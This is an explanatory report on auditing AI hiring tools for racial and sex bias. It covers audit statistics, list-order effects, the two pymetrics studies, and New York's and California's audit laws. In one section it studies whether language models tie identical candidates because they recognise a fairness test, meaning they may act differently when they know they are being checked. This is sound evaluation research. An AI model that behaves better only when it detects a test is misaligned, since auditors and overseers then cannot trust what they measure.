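Morla and colleagues found two such mistakes in their own field, one that creates false alarms and one that makes detection impossible. They gave each application six names and compared the spread between its highest and lowest scores with the model's noise, measured as the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times the noise, and they called this a substantial disparity in an early draft of their paper. But with bell-shaped noise and no bias, the expected ratio is 2.25, because six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. The spread across six names has to be compared with the spread across six identical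 runs.

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and choose a test that cannot detect bias. To see whether names matter, an auditor can shuffle them among the six scores for each application, thousands of times, and check whether the real arrangement stands out. But shuffling never changes an application's highest and lowest scores, so a test of the spread between them would return a p-value of 1 for even the most biased model. Morla and colleagues instead compared each group's average across all applications. In 7,909 decisions by four models, they found a small, consistent effect that half the data would not have revealed. Names that signal white men got the lowest scores in four hiring tests.

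### An audit that tested its own methods

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, suggested that studies of language models disagree because they ask the question in different forms. Lukk gave 14 models 600 appeals for financial help. When the models rated appeals singly from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than white claimants. When they had $10,000 to divide among appeals that were identical except for the names, nearly all the models split it equally. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 when the appeals also told different stories.

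In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 fictitious applications for each field from AgentFairBench, paired each with 40 different names, and sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed.

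The plan compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's, in three fields and three formats, making 36 comparisons. None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, about half of Lukk's figure. Their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, a difference well within what chance could produce. The rating advantage appeared in four of the five models in hiring and was similar in lending, so it may well be real, but it is tiny on a five-point scale.

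Vohra and Ravikiran then checked whether they could have missed something. They planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and measured how much of each the analysis recovered, in standard deviations:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger planted disparities. For the two smaller ones, the intervals included zero, so the analysis could not distinguish them from no disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the effects Lukk reported are similar in size to the smaller ones, so the planted disparities alone can't settle the dispute.

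Their equivalence tests, which used Lukk's two figures as tolerances, are stronger evidence. For ratings in hiring, the data ruled out a difference between Black and white names of more than 0.084 points, just inside the tolerance of 0.090. For rankings in hiring, the first sample was too small, so they added 600 sets of four applications and could then rule out a difference of more than 0.052 places, inside the tolerance of 0.067. They disclose that they ordered the extra data after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the minimum detectable effects for rankings were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so the study could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found.

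They also reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Both effects were in the published direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Lukk's result may depend on something in those appeals or on how the models ranked them, but the study does not show which.

### The order of the candidates

The candidate listed first in a set of four gained 0.11 places on average. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex on the rankings. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so list order mattered about as much as any demographic signal, and possibly more.

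The direction of the order effect varies. Roy and colleagues showed four other models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified, and all four chose the better candidate more often when that résumé came second. With two of the models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the better candidate lost more than half the time when their résumé came first.

An auditor who always put the white candidate first could find a racial bias in a model that has none, or miss a real one. Because nobody can predict which position a given model favors, the auditor cannot apply a standard correction. Each group has to appear in each position equally often, as in Vohra and Ravikiran's design.

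### Models that recognise the test

Lukk's equal splits may mean that a model behaves well because it recognises a test of bias. Lukk offers two other explanations: the prompts may resemble examples from the model's training, or equal shares may be the right answer for identical appeals. Vohra and Ravikiran examined this with four kinds of set. Afterwards, in a new session, they showed each model its own request and asked what the purpose had been, either as an open question or with a list of five possible answers.

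| What differs among the four candidates | Sets tied | "Fairness test", from the list | "Fairness test", in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the race that the name signals | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and the quality of the application | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Only the quality of the application (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the candidates differed in race or in a hobby, so the ties are not specific to race and don't show that a model is hiding a preference. They also don't show that a model is fair, because a model that ties every set gives the auditor no differences to measure. Recognition and identical content always occurred together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

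The other rows show how much the recognition rate depends on the question. When offered a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose it for 70 per cent of the disguised sets. They chose it just as often for placebo sets, which contained no racial comparison. When asked an open question, they described only 2 per cent of the disguised sets that way. The list evidently prompted the answer, though the open question may understate recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. An auditor who wants to see ordinary behaviour should submit applications one at a time or mix candidates of different quality.

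Vohra and Ravikiran list several other limits. Names were the only signal of race and sex, and there were only 12 applications per field. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, while employers may leave it on. When the researchers switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009. They sorted the answers to the open question with a fixed list of keywords that nobody had validated. The equivalence bounds leave out variation from one run to the next.

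One of the researchers' own checks gave a misleading result. They reworded the rating instruction and tested it on a smaller sample, where Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But the schedule that matched names to applications had given Black names the weaker applications. Those averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications given white names. When the researchers accounted for this difference, the effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points.

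### A checklist

1. Plant a disparity as large as the smallest gap that matters, and run the full analysis on it several times. It should find the gap in about four runs out of five. Altering finished scores tests only the arithmetic, so where possible the auditor should also plant a bias in a copy of the software, such as a rule that deducts points for certain names.
2. Run a placebo comparison, for example between two random halves of the same group. About one in 20 should be significant at the 5 per cent level. If many more are, the analysis is producing false alarms.
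3. Use several formats, starting with the employer's own. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no test alone would have missed the change.
4. Repeat identical requests to measure the noise, even at a temperature of zero. Roy and colleagues made 20 calls for each résumé. Twenty answers about one résumé still count as one applicant in the significance test.
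5. Check the balance of every subsample before looking at its results. Each group should have the same applications, in the same positions, equally often.

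## One vendor examined twice: the pymetrics case

Even a well-designed test can miss a disparity if the people in it differ from those who later apply for the job. The best-documented example is pymetrics, whose screening software two academic teams have examined. In 2020, Wilson and colleagues tested the check that pymetrics ran on each model before releasing it and concluded that the company passed. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues published an analysis of the released models' recommendations for real applicants and found adverse impact in dozens of positions.

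### From games to a recommendation

Applicants to a pymetrics client play a set of short online games, twelve of which are the same for every job. The company designed a balloon-popping game to measure willingness to take risks. Other games measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and planning. Software turns each person's play into numerical features (64 in the version the 2020 auditors saw), and a model scores them. The company keeps the results for 330 days and reuses them if the person applies for another job it screens.

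To build a model, the company needed game results from three sets of people:

- At least 50 of the client's current employees in the job, chosen because they did it well.
- A sample of earlier players, who stood in for the likely applicants. The company trained the model to tell the employees from these players.
- A test population, usually of more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. The company calculated impact ratios on these people, and retrained or abandoned the model if a ratio fell below 0.8.

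The last step is there because the model favors people who resemble the client's existing staff. If a firm's best salespeople are mostly white men, the model may reward a style of play that is more common among white men, even though it never receives anyone's race or sex.

### The 2020 audit

Northeastern University and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020, and the auditors did the work that summer. The company paid in instalments and made the last payment before it saw the results. If the auditors found a problem, they had to give the company 30 days to fix it before disclosing it publicly. The auditors put the contract, the budget and the non-disclosure agreement online.

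The company supplied eight notebooks, files that hold code and its output. One was a blank template, and six came from recent work for clients. The company had picked five of the six at random, and the other because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The eighth notebook came with all the data behind one client's model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. Finally, they watched a data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the code they had read was the code the company used.

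Wilson, Mislove and colleagues give the fullest account in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, which they wrote without the company's co-authors. They asked five questions:

1. Does the code calculate impact ratios as the company's documents describe, for both sexes and five racial groups? It did.
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input? They did not. Only the test population had those labels.
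3. Can a client get a biased model past the check by supplying manipulated data? The auditors tried and failed.
4. Would the company's procedures catch a careless or dishonest employee? The auditors thought they offered reasonable protection.
5. Does the way the company prepares its data distort the check? The auditors found no effect large enough to matter.

For the third question, the auditors imagined a client that wanted a biased model and could invent any employee data. It might submit data on only white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as 50 people. When the auditors built datasets that over-represented groups such as white men, the program either found no model that met the four-fifths rule and stopped, or produced one that did. This is good evidence that a client could not bypass the check. But the auditors judged each model by its results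 on the company's test population, so they would have counted an attack as failed if the model passed there but was biased among real applicants.

The answer to the fourth question depended more on people than on code. The software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and on a second data scientist who reviewed the work before release.

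The fifth concerned the company's use of median values to fill gaps in a player's results. Black players had more gaps than other groups, and the groups also tended to play differently, so filling the gaps with medians could have made the groups look more alike than they were and hidden a disparity. To test this, the auditors took the 8,120 people in one test population with complete records, deleted between 10 and 50 per cent of the values, and filled them back in by seven methods. The company's method reproduced the original data least accurately.

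The method used to fill gaps in the test population's data made little difference to the bias check. When the auditors used the other methods, the company's chosen model still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. They also trained new models on data filled in by each method. The fairest of these identified 68 per cent of the client's successful employees, compared with 75 per cent for the original. These results come from one client's data, and the auditors warned that the comparison between methods might not hold for other clients.

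Their verdict was that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the limits they had listed.

### What the audit left out

The limits were considerable. Some were terms that the auditors had agreed with the company in advance. The auditors also considered themselves, as computer scientists, unqualified to judge the games, and they had no data from the newest ones. The audit did not cover:

- whether the four-fifths rule was the right standard;
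- combinations of race and sex, such as Black women;
- whether the games measure anything that matters for the job;
- models that the company had customised for particular clients;
- a newer set of numerical and logical games;
- the company's retests of models already in use, which it called back-testing.

The auditors also warned that they could not directly audit whether the test population resembled the people who would apply. It contained only players who had applied for jobs at the company's earlier clients and had chosen to state their race and sex. The company provided an internal study of about 40,000 applicants to four clients, which suggested that willingness to state race and sex did not differ much between groups. The company also showed that its players came from 191 countries. Wilson and colleagues found this evidence somewhat reassuring but did not consider it proof that the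 population suited every job.

The auditors gave another reason not to worry too much that the test population might be unrepresentative. Pymetrics said it retested each model on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. That would be a sensible safeguard, but it was also one of the things the auditors had not audited.

### Real applicants, one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records such a retest would use. The data cover 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the findings. Its data scientists discussed data cleaning with the researchers and recommended the cut-off the researchers used to separate "recommend" from "do not recommend".

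The researchers first pooled all the positions, then tested each one separately for an impact ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap, correcting for multiple tests.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
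| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8. But about one in ten of the positions with enough data had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Without the correction for multiple tests, the count rises from 82 positions to 136, or 17.6 per cent. The lower figure is safer to quote because the correction should keep false alarms to about four of the 82. However, the correction also discards some real disparities, so an agency investigating a single employer might reasonably look at any of the 136.

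The researchers calculated that another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants to these positions would have succeeded if Black applicants had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group. The average gap was therefore 29 percentage points, five times the pooled gap between Black and white applicants.

The figures are even higher when race and sex are combined, an analysis the 2020 audit excluded by agreement. About 44 per cent of Black women's applications and 35 per cent of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them. Part of the increase comes from comparing each group with whichever of many small groups had the highest rate. For women as a whole, the figure was 0.6 per cent.

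Some of the publicity misreported the study. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) gives 26 per cent as the share of Black applicants who applied to an affected position, but that is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to affected positions. The share of applicants is 30.7 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, makes the same error and states that the tools "increase racial bias". The study cannot support that claim, because it did not compare the models with what the same employers would otherwise have used.

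The largest gap in the evidence is that 59.8 per cent of applicants have no recorded race. The researchers could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and the z-test would often have missed even a serious disparity in those with fewer applicants. They expect they underestimated the total. This is very likely true of the number of people affected, since some of the unlabelled applicants to the 82 positions must be Black. The percentages could be too high or too low, because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about race, and those that allow it may not be typical.

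Many of the jobs were also outside the United States. Only 16 per cent of applicants gave the United States as their country, over half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is a reasonable benchmark for jobs abroad, but failing it for those jobs would not be evidence of a breach of American law.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs:

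| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

White applicants do badly in the warehouse job and Black applicants do badly in the finance job. Both gaps are statistically significant, but they disappear when the results for the two jobs are pooled. A Black applicant who wanted the finance job doesn't benefit from the vendor favoring Black applicants for the warehouse job.

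Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, used a similar example in an interview with Smith (2026) for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* and called it roughly the pattern they had found. The published figures only partly fit that description, because just four positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so large disparities in opposite directions were rare. Averaging probably hid the adverse impact mainly by combining the affected positions with many others where the gap was small.

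Some cancelling does seem to have happened. If Black applicants for the affected positions had been recommended at the top group's rate, their pooled rate would have been about 60 per cent, higher than the white rate. So Black applicants probably did relatively well elsewhere, or applied more often for jobs where most people passed.

Grouping positions by occupation can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. Across management jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 5 of the 34 positions tested had adverse impact.

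Pooling does provide enough data to detect a small bias that runs through all of a vendor's models, and it includes positions too small to test alone. But employers hire for one job at a time, and the Uniform Guidelines assess adverse impact by job. The company's own manual, which Wilson and colleagues quote, required staff to run the adverse-impact test separately for each combination of position and location. An auditor with a vendor's full records should report both pooled and separate analyses, even where the law allows pooling, as New York's does.

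### Why both reports can be right

In the 2020 audit, the Northeastern auditors tested a check that the company ran before any real applicant had used the model. In a separate, later study, the company's own researchers analysed real candidates, reported only aggregate results, and found no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. The new pooled figures agree with theirs, so the dispute with that study is about whether aggregate results are enough.

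A model can pass that check and then fail in use even if its code has no errors. Suppose a model recommends 80 per cent of people who play the balloon game cautiously and 40 per cent of those who play boldly. In the test population, half of the Black players and half of the white players are cautious, so the model recommends 60 per cent of each group and the impact ratio is 1. Among the employer's actual applicants, however, 70 per cent of the white applicants but only 20 per cent of the Black applicants are cautious. The model then recommends 68 per cent of the white applicants and 48 per cent of the Black ones, a ratio of 0.71.

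Nobody has shown that this happened. Some of the 82 positions may have used customised models, which the auditors excluded, or models from before or after the summer of 2020. Staff may have released a few models without a proper check. The researchers could not see how the company had developed its models, and co-author Dan Jurafsky told Stanford University that they do not know the cause. Bana told Smith she would guess that some ways of playing the games act as proxies for race. She noted that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line.

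Whatever the cause, the company's retests were supposed to catch models that failed on real applicants. The results suggest they did not always do so in time, though the company may have found and replaced some of the models after the applications came in. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, could presumably check its records to show whether it did. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver did not respond to a request for comment. The researchers cannot share their copy of the data because their agreement forbade it and required them to delete everything when their access ended in December 2025.

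The auditors' narrow finding, that the code did what the company said it did, still holds after the later study. But they also wrote in their summary that the process results in models that conform to the four-fifths rule, and they had evidence for that only on the company's test population.

### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for people whom the company's models rejected for every job they applied for. An ordinary comparison of selection rates would not reveal this, because the people rejected need not belong to any one group. Such repeated rejection can happen automatically because 42 models each served more than one employer, and an applicant with stored game results gets the same score from the same model each time. Even different models used much the same features.

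Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the average in these data, only about 3 per cent would have been rejected for all four. The researchers also allowed for each position's actual rejection rate and still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

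To see whether those people could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of its applicants. None of the 939 people with usable results failed every model, and the least successful got 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs connected to those they had already tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

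The researchers attribute the excess to employers' shared dependence on one vendor, citing an experiment by Kline and colleagues in which fictitious applicants to 108 large firms were rejected everywhere about as often as chance predicts. But that experiment deliberately used similarly qualified applicants. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate may be rejected by ten firms that don't share any software. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot say how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

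## Audits required by law

Pymetrics chose to give both teams of researchers access, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited every year and publish the results. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

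### Which tools count

The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and to fully remote jobs associated with such an office. It also applies to any employment agency located in the city. Screening applicants counts as an employment decision even if a person later makes the final choice. Searching a bank of résumés or inviting people to apply does not count, because under DCWP's guidance the law protects only people who have already applied for a particular job.

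The software also has to meet two tests. First, a computer must have worked out, at least in part, which inputs to use and how much weight to give each one. The program described earlier that rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than a year would therefore need no audit if a person wrote the rule, even though its impact ratio for women was 0.67.

Second, the software's output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rule, this happens in three situations:

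- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including a person's.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and references 20 per cent. The score does not outweigh the interview, so it does not meet the second description, and the employer needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule people's decisions. A low score would still lead the employer to reject many applicants.

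### What the rule requires

The auditor calculates the selection or scoring rates and impact ratios described earlier by sex, by race and for each combination of the two. If the tool sorts candidates into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type. An employer must stop using the tool once its latest audit is more than a year old, and must keep the audit results online for at least six months after last using the tool.

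Auditors must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, they also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. A vendor may hire the auditor and collect the data, but the employer is responsible if no valid audit exists. The rule does not mention audit fees, and the city neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. In a comment on the draft rule, posted on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, one member of the public argued that auditors are an industry with their own economic interests, and that the city should regulate them as other fields regulate their auditors.

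The rule gives three examples of which data an employer may rely on:

| Employer's experience with the tool | Its own records alone | Records pooled with other employers' | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used it | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
| Six months, too few records | Not enough | Allowed if it contributes its own | Allowed |
| Three years, enough records | Allowed | Allowed if it contributes its own | Not allowed |

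Enough data means enough for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase that DCWP has not defined and leaves to the auditor to interpret. The phrase is confusing because statistical significance describes a difference, not a dataset. A clearer rule would state the smallest gap that the auditor must be able to detect with the data.

Employers can pool their data even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs, and the rule sets no minimum for how much each contributes. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 men and 10,000 women. One employer contributed 100 of each, and its tool selected 50 of the men and 25 of the women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. If the tool selected half of the other men and half of the other women, the pooled ratio is 0.995, and the employer can publish that figure as its audit.

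Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 on time has complied. According to DCWP's guidance, the law does not require employers to act on the results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

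Employers also have to tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, objected that the wait would delay urgent hiring. The adopted rule largely avoids this problem by letting an employer post one general notice on its website, so that it has to wait only once. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rule states that employers need not provide one. DLA Piper nevertheless describes this as a right to opt out.

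### What the published audits contain

No public collection of the audits existed when Gerchick and colleagues began looking for them in July 2023. After hundreds of hours of searching, they found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. They counted the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They identified only 11 auditors, and three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

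Researchers found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report put the share using applicant-tracking software above 98 per cent. The gap is not a reliable measure of lawbreaking, because some of these companies may not hire in New York and much of their software may fall outside the law's definition.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier collected 386 ratios from 13 reports and found that 96 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Both findings can be true of the same tools because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one that did. Real ratios are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative.

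Gerchick and colleagues also separated each audit's results into sets by sex, by race and by the combination of the two. In 23 per cent of the sets, at least one ratio was below 0.8, and none of those sets was by sex alone. In 41 per cent of those sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59 per cent had no clear pattern, which would be expected if many of the low ratios came from very small groups.

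These percentages don't measure how common discrimination is among hiring tools in New York. Missing data on race and sex could move many of the ratios across the threshold, a few audits used random scores, and the audits come only from organisations that chose to publish them.

Readers often cannot tell whose applicants an audit describes. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues think these audits probably repeat results from the same analyses. This may be legal, because the rule allows pooling data across employers. But a JetBlue applicant could be reading results that come mostly from people who applied to a bank or a clothing shop.

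The audits often lacked basic facts too. In 86 per cent of them, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. In 62 per cent they could not identify the job. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, but others had posted the new audit at the old web address, erasing the previous one. Without a version number for the tool, even two surviving audits are hard to compare, because a change in the ratios could come from the software or from the applicants.

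The published claims were sometimes much stronger than the evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants had no recorded race or sex, and the researchers found no audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public page. They also want employers to keep old audits online, publish the figures in a machine-readable format, identify the tool's version and cover more groups than the law now names. Most of this would cost employers very little, since the auditor already has the information.

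### Employers that publish nothing

Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for when an employer has posted no audit and outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law. The employer may not use such software, may give it too little weight to be covered, or may be ignoring the law. Since the employer makes the first judgement about whether the law applies, a missing audit is not evidence of a violation.

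The law also gives employers a reason to avoid being covered by it. An employer whose audit produces a bad ratio must either stop using the tool or publish a figure that a rejected applicant's lawyer could quote. Employers can avoid the audit by giving the score less weight or by giving up the software. Some have given up the software even though no one was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

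Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law and studied the public comments on the draft rules. As Gerchick and colleagues recount, auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick the most flattering analysis. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool and the law's limitation to race and sex. As a result, a New York audit need not examine age, disability or pregnancy, although workplace discrimination on all three grounds has long been a concern.

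### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, is the fullest public summary. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

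DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line by posing as complainants, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

Even a well-run telephone line would miss most violations, because DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used. The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had received so few complaints and conducted so few investigations of its own that it probably would not have seen such evidence if it existed.

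The Comptroller also rechecked 32 companies that DCWP had examined. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. DCWP's staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 17 possible violations are unconfirmed, and several may concern the same company, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample also came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits. The Comptroller's figure therefore does not cover employers that published none, where the worst violations would be.

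DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it cited limited resources and declined to study why complaints are so rare, set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals weaken the promises considerably, because better complaint handling will not detect violations that nobody knows to report.

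In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still linked to the 2023 rule and guidance. It listed the three failures that people can report and linked to the complaint form. The page is weak evidence about enforcement, since the department could increase inspections without updating it. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

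### California's register of auditors

New York requires audits but barely regulates auditors. California has started by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires any company to have an audit.

The first, AB 1405, creates the register described earlier, which becomes compulsory in January 2029. To register, an auditor must list its certifications, describe its services in up to 500 words, and supply its procedures and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law, as reproduced by CalMatters, requires no examination, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

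Registered auditors take on several duties:

- They may not audit a company if they have a relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as one.
- They may not evaluate controls or systems that they largely designed, built or ran for the company.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit.
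- They must report the audit's limitations, including any gaps in their evidence or access.
- They must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years.
- They may not punish employees who report misconduct to the authorities.

An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the violation, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can meet most of the duties by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

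The rule on limitations improves on New York's law, which lets an employer publish a table of ratios without any warning about how to read it. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few exist for bias testing.

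The second law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. These organizations may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant change in its funding.

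The legislature greatly reduced the legal protection a company gains from such an assessment. An early draft would have given the developer of a certified system a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later draft would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted text, as given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that followed a recognised standard relevant in court but not conclusive. This makes the scheme less attractive to companies, but it is sensible while audits can easily miss faults.

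### Objections to the California laws

In a letter opposing an earlier bill, AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and to face legal consequences for misconduct. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, concluded from the letter that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules for auditors.

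The committee's list of bills suggests that this was a significant obstacle. By July 2026 California had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit. Legislators had removed audit requirements from bills on advanced AI models, biased health software and companion chatbots. AB 1018, which would require developers of systems for "consequential decisions" about people to hire independent auditors, was still waiting for a Senate vote.

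The Chamber separately objected to SB 813, which then proposed a seven-member commission to write AI standards for every industry. It argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other industry. The legislature dropped the commission and gave a narrower job to the Government Operations Agency, with working groups of engineers and safety experts to advise it.

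TechNet, a technology trade association, argued that a California standard would add to a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar schemes. The enacted law only partly addresses this objection, because it requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent audits done for other purposes only as far as is practicable.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI said that it would prefer a federal requirement but called the laws a step in the right direction. Whether they lead to such a system depends on later legislation. Until then, a Californian employer that doubts its hiring software can decide not to have it examined.

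### Europe and Colorado

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk but lets providers check their own products against its requirements, without an outside auditor. It sets no minimum impact ratio. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required employers that use high-risk systems to do their own yearly impact assessments. The state's draft test for insurers is separate from this law. Lawmakers have changed the timetables of both laws since passing them, so companies need to check the current text for dates.

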